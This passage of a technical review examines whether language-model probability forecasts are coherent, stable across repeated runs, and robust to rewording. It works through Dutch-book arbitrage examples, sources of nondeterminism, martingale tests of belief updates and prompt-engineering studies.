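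In one especially incoherent case from the study, the model estimated probabilities for a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833.

The bettor buys a third of a contract on each part and sells a third of a contract on the whole. The purchases cost 0.2611 and the sale brings in 0.2722. If the return lands between −1 and 1, one of the purchased contracts pays exactly what the bettor owes on the one sold; otherwise, none of the contracts pays. The bettor keeps the difference of about 0.011 in either case.

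Those three probabilities equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the prompt listed the stock's last 60 daily returns. The model may have counted how many of those returns fell in each range and miscounted by two. If so, the contradiction is a counting error and only weak evidence about whether the model has conflicting views of the stock.

### Fifteen models on a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each one, they showed the model the stock's previous 60 returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. The ranges, alone or combined, make 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model could not see the other questions or answers.

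The study covered 15 models, but 345,500 of its 365,100 requests went to one of them, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The average profit per unit staked was lowest for that model, at 0.002, and highest for Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.199. On an average stock-day, at least one of Mistral's 14 answers would have had to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent.

Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so models with similar accuracy can differ widely in coherence. Part of this contrast comes from the scales, because a model can reduce its arbitrage profit to zero, but nobody can predict daily stock returns well enough to get a Brier score near zero. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew the exact odds would still expect to score about 0.205 on these 14 questions.

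A fairer comparison is the number of model pairs whose differences are too large to put down to chance. Of the 105 pairs, 101 differed by that much in profit and only 32 in Brier score. Models that ranked higher on coherence also tended to rank higher on accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91.

The contradictions were small for the best model, GPT-OSS-120B. Its average profit was 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, and its profit reached 0.01 on only six of the 100 stock-days. Rounding to four decimal places could explain at most 0.00005, so the contradictions were not just rounding error, but they would change few decisions.

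GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the models tested, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each one reasoned before answering.

The researchers also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, about four times the next-day figure. Researchers can detect these contradictions now, before the outcomes needed to calculate a Brier score are known.

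### Asking the questions together

The more detailed experiments all used GPT-OSS-120B. In one, Andrews and Sarkar showed the model two stocks together and added 16 joint questions, such as whether both would fall by more than one standard deviation. Adding these questions raised the average profit by 0.0024.

Adding questions can never lower the largest profit, because the bettor can ignore them. The researchers therefore also compared sets of eight questions that differed in how tightly they were logically linked. In the tightly linked sets for two stocks, the probability that stock A would land in one range had to equal the sum of four other answers, each giving the probability that A would land in that range and stock B in one of its four ranges. The more tightly linked sets had a higher average profit, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

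Incoherence also depended on the information in the prompt. It fell when the researchers supplied the number of past returns in each range, as expected if some of the contradictions were counting errors. It rose sharply when they told the model to count the returns itself and then apply its judgment. Adding a real news headline about the company also raised it considerably, so more information can make a set of forecasts less coherent.

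Asking all 14 questions in a single request nearly eliminated the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would cause. Pairing each event with its opposite also helped, but pairing loosely related events made the answers less coherent. The model can evidently give coherent probabilities when it sees all the questions together, but two people who ask about related events in separate conversations can still get answers that conflict.

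Averaging five answers to each question had a much smaller effect, reducing the profit only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. This weakens the defense that the contradictions are just noise around a single belief. Averaging would shrink random noise, but most of GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions recurred in every run.

### Coffee, a phone battery and a gut feeling

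The most striking experiment added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. There were seven notes, and the researchers tested each one separately, placing it between the stock's past returns and the question. In the notes, the requester

- had drunk coffee that morning
- had a phone battery at 70%
- had about 10% of their savings invested in the company
- was scared about what the stock might do
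- loved gambling and taking big risks
- felt really optimistic
- knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

The notes about gut feeling and optimism raised incoherence the most, with the largest increases roughly tenfold. The notes about coffee, the battery, savings and fear also produced statistically significant increases. The paper does not list the gambling note among the significant ones.

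The same note accompanied all 14 questions, so even if the investor's optimism was evidence about the stock and justified changing the probabilities, the new probabilities should still have been consistent with one another.

Small movements in the answers could produce a tenfold increase. Suppose a model would normally give the four ranges 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. If the gut feeling pulls each answer a twentieth of the way toward 70%, the answers become 13%, 41.5%, 41.5% and 13%, which add up to 109%. A bettor who sells a quarter of a contract on each range is then guaranteed a profit of 0.0225. That is about ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual average, although no answer has moved by more than three percentage points.

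### Contradictions about world events

Stock returns are an unusual subject, and GPT-OSS-120B is only one model. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports a similar test of three models, using 30 groups of related political, economic and technological questions based on ForecastBench. Some groups paired an event with its opposite, some raised a threshold in steps, and some described the same event in two ways. These are some of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate chats.

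| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 55% |
| Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% |
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will China not do so? | 88% |
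| Will fighting between India and Pakistan kill at least 1,000 people before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

The answers about Donbass are the strangest, because they give a higher probability to Russia controlling 75% of the region than to it controlling 70%, even though it can't do the first without the second. If contracts were priced at these probabilities, a bettor who bought half a contract on 70% and sold half a contract on 75% would be guaranteed a profit of 0.10.

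When each question came in a separate chat, more than half of the groups contained a contradiction for almost every combination of model and question type. When the questions came one after another in the same chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The stock study's result on grouping therefore seems to hold for other subjects and models.

The high rates somewhat overstate the incoherence. Filbry and colleagues counted even tiny deviations as contradictions and sampled the answers with some randomness, so instability alone would produce contradictions. Some rewordings were also inexact. One pair of questions asked whether courts would "block" a set of postal voting rules and whether they would "strike down" them, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

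These results also help explain the almost perfect logical consistency that Yang and colleagues found in Prophet Arena, where models forecast all of an event's outcomes together, much like answering in a single chat. Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that carries over from one chat to the next. A less favorable reading is that the first answer in a chat may be arbitrary, and the model then makes later answers fit it.

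Some capable models do pass the simplest test of coherence, which is whether their probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, used answers from 553 people who had been asked before the 2020 election how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states. They gave GPT-5 profiles matching those people and asked it the same questions. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%.

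But GPT-5 sometimes gave "A and B" a higher probability than one of the two events alone, which is like rating a win in both Ohio and Missouri as likelier than a win in Missouri. Unlike the human participants, it never rated the combination above both events. A model can therefore give almost perfectly consistent probabilities to an event and its opposite and still be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees it a loss.

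A forecasting agent's probabilities can also be incoherent when different models answer different parts of a question. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes an agent forecasting which sector would produce the largest stock market debut by an American AI startup in 2026. The agent sent each of four sectors to a separate specialist model, and none of the specialists knew that the four sectors covered every possibility. Their probabilities summed to 250% instead of 100%. A bettor who sold a quarter of a contract on each sector, priced at these probabilities, would collect 0.625 and pay out 0.25, for a guaranteed profit of 0.375.

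Kotawala also tested 1,876 groups of related questions, dividing each group among four models. Even after he adjusted each model's own answers to be coherent, the combined forecasts contradicted each other in 33% to 94% of the groups, depending on the test. Averaging coherent forecasts from all four models on every question would avoid the problem but require four times as many forecasts. The teams of bots that match top human forecasters average their forecasts, so this result concerns agents that divide up the questions instead.

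### A pattern familiar from human judgment

Researchers had found systematic contradictions in much older models. In early 2024, Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. They combined the answers into sums that should always equal zero. Two of them were

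P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

and

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B).

When people answer such questions, the first sum is close to zero on average, because it adds two probabilities and subtracts two. The second sum adds two and subtracts only one, and it is too high. Sums with two more additions than subtractions are about twice as far off as the second. The models' errors followed the same pattern but were smaller in larger models.

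Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. Suppose a person has an underlying belief θ about an event. To produce a number, the person imagines N cases drawn from that belief, then mixes in β imaginary cases where the event happens and β where it doesn't. The average answer is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, so every answer moves a fifth of the way toward 50%. The four added 0.1s cancel out in the first sum, but one of the three in the second is left over, so the second sum is 0.1 even if the underlying beliefs are fully coherent.

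The match with human errors doesn't prove that models think like people. Zhu and Griffiths note that someone who answered 50% to every question would produce a similar pattern. Their stronger evidence is that the models' answers varied most from run to run when they averaged around 50%. People's answers also vary this way, as the theory predicts.

The most common check, whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, can also fail to detect a pull toward 50%. If a model's underlying probabilities for the two are 90% and 10%, the formula turns them into 82% and 18%, which still add up to 100%. But if its underlying probabilities for three exclusive outcomes are 60%, 30% and 10%, they become 58%, 34% and 18%, which add up to 110%.

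Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, shows a similar pattern. It is a typed-decision model, which answers yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev on 160 reading tasks in which exactly one of three labels was correct. For each label, the study asked separately whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two did. The tasks had existing answers, so the study tests whether the probabilities are logically consistent, not how well Jev forecasts.

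The sum of Jev's probabilities that a label did and did not apply differed from 100% by an average of 6.4 points. Li and colleagues sent every request twice and estimated that random variation alone would produce a gap of only 1.3 points. When Jev gave a separate probability for each of the three labels, the three added up to 114% on average and exceeded 100% on 159 of the 160 tasks.

Pulling coherent probabilities about 28% of the way toward 50% would reproduce that total. It would also produce averages of 38% for single labels and 62% for pairs of labels, close to Jev's actual averages of 38% and 62.4%. But it doesn't explain Jev's average of 67.4% on the questions containing "not", which described the same events as the questions about pairs. Unlike GPT-OSS-120B, Jev became no more coherent when it received all the questions about a task in one request.

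For comparison, Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, with its reasoning mode switched off. The totals of its written probabilities missed 100% by an average of 12.2 points. When the researchers instead read the probabilities the model assigned to the words "yes" and "no", the average gap was 29.3 points. The written probabilities tended to add up to more than 100% and the word probabilities to less, so incoherence in one kind of probability is a poor guide to incoherence in the other.

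### Why training might produce contradictions

Dragonevskiy (2026) argues in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that training models to predict text naturally produces some contradictions. Suppose half of the writers in the training data claim that a tax cut will raise growth, and the other half deny it. Each writer is consistent, but those who make the claim write formally 70% of the time, and those who deny it write formally 30% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a 70% chance when asked formally and a 30% chance when asked casually. If the model traded at those odds, a bettor could buy a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true for 30 cents, sell it back for 70 cents, and keep 40 cents whatever happens to growth.

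More data or a larger model would not close this gap, because the model already predicts the text perfectly. A writer's style is evidence about what comes next in the training data, even though a user's casual typing is not evidence about growth.

This might help explain why an optimistic note moves a forecast. It can't explain the contradictions in the basic stock test, where the style of the prompts never changed. Dragonevskiy attributes contradictions within a single format to other causes. The proof also covers only text prediction, whereas companies train chat models further before releasing them.

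### Coherent forecasts can still be useless

A Dutch book shows that at least one of the stated probabilities is wrong, but not which one. If a model gives a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the presidency in 2028 and all other candidates combined a 55% chance, the first number may be right and the second too high, or both may be badly wrong.

The absence of a Dutch book proves even less. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A very cautious forecaster can be just as uninformative. In the test of Jev, someone who gave every label a probability of one third and every "not" a probability of two thirds would have passed every check without reading the tasks. Jev's answers did contain information, since the label it rated most probable was correct in 64% of the tasks.

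Overconfidence can make a model look better on coherence tests, because probabilities close to 0% and 100% add up easily. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent, but it also gave its answer a probability of nearly 100% on most questions.

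## Whether the same question gets the same answer twice

A model can give different probabilities when asked the identical question twice, and this instability alone explains some of the contradictions between its answers. The size of the change depends on its cause, and forecasting agents have more sources of variation than bare models.

### Where the variation comes from

Part of the variation is deliberate. The software around a model usually picks each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours more likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier Bank of England example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of "70" from 50% to about 66%. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the answer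 never changes.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

Rounding would give the same result every time if the chip always added numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates this with one calculation that gave identical results in a thousand runs on the same chip. But a server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests in the group affects the order of addition. The same question can then get slightly different token probabilities depending on how busy the server is. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a tiny difference can change which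 of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Differences can also occur when a server handles requests one at a time, and *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces these to whether the server reuses stored calculations from earlier requests.

Operators can make answers reproducible, but this slows processing. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a mode that fixes the order of the additions. *LLM-42* (2026) tested an earlier method and found that a single request for a reproducible answer cut the speed of the whole group of requests processed together by 56%.

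Small differences can grow as a model reasons. One changed token near the start can lead it to base its forecast on the Bank's past decisions instead of the latest inflation figure, which may change the probability it gives. This can happen even at temperature zero. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which the number and type of chips affected reasoning models' answers, and even their accuracy, at that setting.

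An agent's forecasts can also vary because two runs may search for different things. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent whose five forecasts for a question sometimes differed widely depending on its search queries. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives the example of an announcement that moved a prediction market's odds to between 95% and 99%, so a run that missed it could give a very different forecast from one that found it. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the deliberate randomness, and the web, the server and the provider's current version of the model can still change between runs.

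### How much the answers change

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, measured the combined effect of these sources in an agent called AuditForecast. The agent starts with a base probability, using a quantitative model where one fits the question. It then looks for factors that the base probability leaves out and multiplies the odds (the chance of yes divided by the chance of no) by a number for each one.

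The researchers ran the agent five times on each of 50 Polymarket questions. The standard deviation of the five forecasts averaged 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with GPT-5.4-mini, so two runs on the same question would typically differ by 4 or 5 percentage points. The standard deviation was below 0.10 on 94% to 96% of the questions, and the forecasts varied much more on the other two or three.

One of the agent's forecasts shows how such differences can arise. On May 19, 2026, it estimated the chance that Apple's shares would close above $300 that day, starting from an overnight price of $296.71. To estimate how far the price usually moves in a day, it blended a figure of 1.47% from recent trading with one of 1.59% from option prices, which gave a base probability of 23.6%. The first figure alone would have given 22.6% and the second 24.4%, and the agent did sometimes use just one of them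 on other stock questions. It then cut the odds by 15% because stock index futures had fallen. If it had missed that news, its final forecast would have been 21% instead of 19%.

The interpretation of evidence also varied between runs. When the same factor came up in several runs, GPT-5.4 classified it consistently as favouring yes or no in 86% of cases, and the smaller model did so in 88%. AuditForecast's fixed procedure probably makes it steadier than an agent that reads some news and gives a probability.

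Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, tested the stability of optimism ratings, which are numbers on a scale similar to that of probabilities but are not probabilities of events. They asked GPT-5.4 to play the chief financial officer of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. They did this for 6,075 survey responses from real executives, sending each prompt three times. Differences between survey responses accounted for about 96% of the variance in the model's scores, and differences between repeated runs for only 4%.

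A share of 96% can coexist with changes that matter on a single question. The share is

B / (B + W),

where B is the variance between questions and W is the variance between runs on the same question. Suppose a model's forecasts vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points, and its repeated answers to any one question scatter by 6 points. The share is 900 / (900 + 36), or 96%. If the same model forecasts only close calls, and its forecasts vary by just 6 points from question to question, the share drops to 50%. The model is exactly as unstable as before, and someone with only one question faces the same 6-point scatter either way.

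In the survey study, the model's scores had a standard deviation of 16.2 across responses, while the standard deviation across the three runs of a prompt averaged 2.2. Many prompts included the executive's past answers and the model's own earlier forecasts for that person, which probably kept the three runs similar.

The share of variance that comes from repeating the same question is very different when the cases are alike. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had models examine each sample of simulated data three times and reach a yes-or-no conclusion each time. Samples within a condition differed only by chance, and variation between runs made up 26% to 46% of the variance, depending on the model. Two runs on the same sample reached different conclusions 12% to 20% of the time.

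### What the noise costs

Let m be the average of the forecasts that a model would give if someone asked the same question endlessly. A single run gives m + e, where the noise e averages zero and has variance s². If the outcome is o, the expected squared error is

E(m + e − o)²

= (m − o)² + 2(m − o)E(e) + E(e²)

= (m − o)² + s².

The middle term disappears because e averages zero whatever the outcome. Noise therefore adds s² to the expected Brier score, so a standard deviation of 0.04 adds 0.0016. That is small compared with AuditForecast's Brier score of about 0.12 on Polymarket questions, but it is half of GPT-5's lead over the Kalshi prices in Prophet Arena. The increase is larger on the noisiest questions, where a standard deviation of 0.10 adds 0.01.

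Averaging k independent runs cuts the variance of the noise to s²/k, so five runs would reduce what noise adds to the Brier score from 0.0016 to about 0.0003. The same formula can be used to estimate a system's noise from how much averaging improves its score. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. If that improvement of 0.0100 is nine tenths of s², as the formula predicts for ten runs, the standard deviation is about 0.105, more than twice AuditForecast's. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) collected five runs on each of 965 questions. For a model trained to minimize its Brier score, taking the median of the five runs lowered the score from 0.165 to 0.161, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.07.

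Averaging can't remove an error that every run shares. Suppose the true chance of an event is q and the model's average forecast is q + b. The expected Brier score of an average of k runs is

q(1 − q) + b² + s²/k.

If the true chance is 60% and the model's answers average 75%, the squared bias, b², is 0.0225. Averaging more runs doesn't reduce that term, because they all share the model's bias. This is one reason some developers combine different models.

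Some errors in the ten-run experiment appear to be shared across runs. If random noise were the only cause of contradictions between answers, averaging ten runs would shrink their squared size by 90%. When the questions covered an event and its opposite, the squared gap between their combined probabilities and 100% fell by 76%, so most of it was noise. The squared gap fell by only 21% for larger sets of exclusive outcomes, so most of it was present in every run.

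### Reading all the candidate numbers at once

Soru and Marshall average all the candidate numbers from a single run, weighted by their token probabilities, instead of asking repeatedly. This removes the scatter that comes from choosing one number at random.

Soru and Marshall also set the temperature to its minimum and found that the probabilities then varied by no more than 1% between runs. They had a language model propose possible events from news trends in February 2024 and checked in October which ones had happened. On 72 events, their system had a Brier score of 0.186, against 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. But the system also searched for news and adjusted its probabilities with a formula fitted to other events, so the result doesn't show how much the averaging helped.

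The method works best for a model that answers immediately, because it misses the arguments the model might have made or the articles it might have found in another run. The token probabilities can also vary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that server-level effects changed them significantly when they were between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly at all when they were near 0 or 1.

A wide spread of candidate numbers, or of answers across runs, might also be a sign of a poor forecast. Some connection is certain, because noise adds its variance to the expected Brier score of a single run. It is harder to tell whether the average of the runs is also worse. Zhu and Griffiths found that answers vary most when they average around 50%, and events with a true chance of 50% are the hardest to predict. Even a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 on them, compared with 0.09 on events with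 a 90% chance. A wide spread could therefore accompany bad scores even if the model made no mistake. A fair test would compare questions that have the same average forecast but different spreads. Soru and Marshall shade their calibration plot by spread but don't run this test.

A narrow spread across runs is only weak evidence that a forecast is accurate, because every run can share the same error. A model that answers 75% every time is still 15 points too high if the true chance is 60%.

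### When the forecast changes over time

People often ask a model the same question again as news arrives. The forecast should then change, but noise makes real changes hard to see. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points (4 × √2), so a rise from 60% on Monday to 65% on Tuesday may be only noise. Averaging five runs each day would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 2.5 points.

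A rational forecaster's revisions should also be unpredictable. Suppose an economist puts the chance of a rate cut at 60% today, and an inflation report is due tomorrow. The report may raise her forecast to 80% or lower it to 40%. If she thinks these are equally likely, her average forecast for tomorrow is 60%, the same as today's. If she expected to say 70% on average tomorrow, she would already have reason to say 70% now. In symbols,

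E(pₜ₊₁ | what the forecaster knows at time t) = pₜ.

A sequence of forecasts is a martingale if the next revision is expected to be zero on average, whatever the earlier forecasts were. A forecaster who underreacts violates this condition by spreading a revision over several days, so that one rise predicts another. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) describes this habit in people who are reluctant to move far from their last forecast. A forecaster who overreacts moves too far and then tends to move back. Noise produces the same reversal, because a forecast that is 6 points too high by chance today will probably be lower tomorrow. Meeting the condition doesn't make a forecaster good, since someone who says 50% every day also meets it.

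He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the rule to the reasoning of six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. As each model reasoned, another model read the text and scored how strongly it leaned toward yes. The researchers then fitted

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief.

If reasoning follows the martingale rule, β₁ is zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject, so reasoning tended to move the models' beliefs further toward the view they started with. The effect was smallest on forecasting questions, where β₁ averaged 0.037 per reasoning step, compared with 0.103 on contested opinions from a Reddit forum. At 0.037, a starting belief 10 points higher leads to a change about 0.4 points higher in each step, and this can build up over many steps.

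Noise in the starting score would push β₁ below zero, so it can't explain these positive values. On forecasting questions, the combinations with larger violations of the rule tended to have worse Brier scores. The models received no new evidence while they reasoned, so the experiment doesn't test how they respond to news.

Economists test whether forecasters react correctly to new information by checking whether changes in their forecasts predict their errors. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) ran this test on simulated series of numbers, asking a model to forecast the next two values after each new one. When the model raised its forecast, the new forecast tended to be too high, especially in series where shocks fade quickly. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) used similar series and found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were nearly rational in short-term forecasts but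 showed human-like biases in longer-term ones.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues published a more detailed test, using stated probabilities, in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026). Each hypothesis concerned a biological result, such as whether a drug raises a gene's activity in a certain type of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 results from other experiments, one at a time, and gave a new probability after each. The researchers held back the experiment that tested each hypothesis directly and used its result as the answer.

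They measured each update as a change in log odds and compared it with the actual difference in the log odds that the hypothesis was right. β is the justified change divided by the model's change. A β of 1 means that updates are the right size, below 1 means overreaction, and above 1 means underreaction.

Every model overreacted. Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without reasoning was the worst, with a β of 0.13. When a model with that β moves from 50% to 91%, it multiplies the odds by 10, but the outcomes justify multiplying them by only 10^0.13, or about 1.35, which gives 57%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less than that, but more than a version of Qwen3 trained with the Brier score, which had a β of 0.89 and was the only model whose margin of error included 1.

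Igoe and colleagues warn that noise exaggerates these figures, because a random jump in the stated probability looks like an update that the evidence didn't justify. One version of Qwen3 avoids this problem by producing a number directly, without random sampling. Its β was 0.41, so noise can't fully explain the overreaction. It also gave extra weight to early results, although their order carried no information.

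AuditForecast provides some evidence of the same problem in forecasts of real events. After a set of stock questions had resolved, Cao and colleagues had another model look up what had happened and assess the factors the agent had used. It judged that 73% pointed in the right direction and 66% had a reasonable weight, with far more overstated than understated. Knowing the outcomes may have biased these judgments. The agent also left out about a quarter of the important factors it could have found. In stock forecasts that resolved on April 22, it included news of a ceasefire with Iran as a factor only about half the time, although that news drove much of the day's rally and often appeared in the agent's own search summaries. An agent can therefore give too much weight to the news it uses while ignoring other news it has already found.

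## Whether wording and framing move the number

Averaging many runs can't remove any effect of the question's wording, because every run uses the same words. Two people who want the same forecast will rarely phrase the question identically, and either may add instructions or opinions. The table shows four kinds of change that should not affect the forecast, at least in simple cases. The original question is whether the Bank of England will cut its main interest rate at its next meeting, and the model's answer is 62%.

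| Change | Example | What should happen to the 62% |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Is the Bank of England's main rate going to come down at its next meeting?" | It stays the same |
| Instruction to the forecaster | "Be careful not to be overconfident." | It stays the same, unless the reasoning improves |
| Negation | "Will the Bank of England fail to cut its main rate at its next meeting?" | It becomes 38% |
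| Hint of the user's belief | "I'm fairly sure they'll cut." | It stays the same, unless the user's view is evidence |

A different answer is sometimes justified. An instruction might lead a model to reason better, and a user who works in finance might have information the model lacks. But paraphrasing or negating a question doesn't justify changing the forecast.

### Telling a wording effect from noise

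If a model answers 62% to one wording and 67% to another, the gap may be only noise, since two AuditForecast runs on an identical question typically differ by about as much. The remedy is to ask each wording several times and compare the averages. If answers to the same wording scatter with a standard deviation of s, and each wording gets k runs, then

variance among the averages = variance caused by wording + s²/k.

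Suppose researchers try six wordings ten times each, the standard deviation across repeated runs of the same wording (s) is 6 percentage points, and the six averages have a standard deviation of 4 points. The variance among the averages is 16, of which noise accounts for 36/10, or 3.6. The remaining 12.4 corresponds to a wording effect with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. With only one run per wording, the six answers would typically have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of that came from the wording.

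Shuffling the requests also helps keep a change in the provider's model partway through from looking like an effect of wording. If the model is an agent that can search, a reworded question may also lead to different searches. Researchers can give every run the same articles to isolate the effect of wording on judgment, or let the agent search afresh to measure the total effect.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 100 replies to each wording for *CheatBench*, and Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) also sampled each wording many times for *Value Leakage*. Other researchers ask once at temperature zero, which removes most of the noise but can exaggerate or hide a small effect. In the earlier example, a model had a 50% chance of answering "70", a 30% chance of "60" and a 20% chance of "80". If a rewording changed these chances to 40%, 41% and 19%, the average answer would only fall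 from 69% to about 68%, but the answer at temperature zero would drop from 70% to 60%.

### Paraphrases

Some of the most careful work on paraphrasing uses questions with known answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models at temperature zero on facts and mathematics, using paraphrases that had passed automatic checks for identical meaning. Each model's accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but many individual answers changed. For up to 23% of questions, depending on the model and subject, the result for the original wording differed from the majority result across the paraphrases. Up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting results.

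Forecasts may be less brittle, because a shift that turns a right answer into a wrong one might move a probability by only a few points. But average scores can hide changes in forecasts too, as they did in Prophet Arena. *KairosAgent* (2026) describes an agent that predicts series of numbers such as air quality readings. Rewording the descriptions the agent used changed its mean squared error by at most 0.002, but that average could also hide changes in individual predictions.

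In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2026) tested different wordings of a forecasting prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the transcript of a European Central Bank press conference, simulated 30 traders with different ways of thinking, and forecast interest rates as each of them. The spread of the 30 forecasts served as a prediction of the next day's market volatility. The test shows how much a forecasting procedure depends on its wording, although the spread is not a probability.

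Collodel wrote 15 variations of the prompt and tried them on 30 conferences. Ten made small changes, such as replacing "trading decision" with "investment choice", and five changed the language more substantially. Differences between conferences accounted for 66% of the variance in the results for three-month rates, 60% for two-year rates and 55% for ten-year rates. The rest came from differences between prompts and from noise.

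Each variation ran only once per conference, so the test can't separate the effect of rewording from random variation between runs. Collodel therefore treats the percentages as approximate lower bounds on how well the measure withstands rewording. When Collodel repeated the original prompt unchanged, differences between conferences accounted for only 10% to 50% of the variance in single runs, which suggests that most of the remaining variance in the rewording test was noise too. Rewording should add to that noise, so the higher figures for the reworded prompts probably reflect which 30 conferences the test used. The test shows no sign that synonyms mattered much, but it could easily have missed a modest effect.

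### Instructions to the forecaster

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better prompts produce better forecasts. It used 38 prompts and 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench that resolved in December 2024. The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, all without search. The control prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%. The other 37 added instructions, such as to consider how often similar events had happened, to reason step by step, or to beware of overconfidence.

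None of them significantly improved the Brier score in the main analysis, and two made it significantly worse. In the table, a negative change is an improvement. The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
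| Beware of round numbers | +0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

A simpler analysis, which ignored that the same questions and models recurred, did find small but significant gains from thinking about frequencies and base rates. Schoenegger and colleagues then tested combinations of the more promising instructions, along with prompts from earlier research and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt writers. They also added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt helped significantly. In the one prompt that did significant harm (+0.023), superforecasters asked the model to estimate how other events would change the odds.

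The published averages suggest why the instruction to use Bayesian reasoning did harm. If each forecast is written as 0.5 + x, then

Brier score = 0.25 + average of x² − average of x(2o − 1),

where o is the outcome, 1 or 0. The x² term is the cost of moving away from 50%, and the last term is the reward for moving in the right direction. The average of x² was about 0.036 with the control prompt and 0.063 with the Bayesian one. That increase of 0.027 is nearly the whole of the damage, so the models became bolder without becoming better informed. Reasoning step by step also made them bolder, raising the average of x² to about 0.053, but their scores improved slightly, so the extra boldness was mostly justified.

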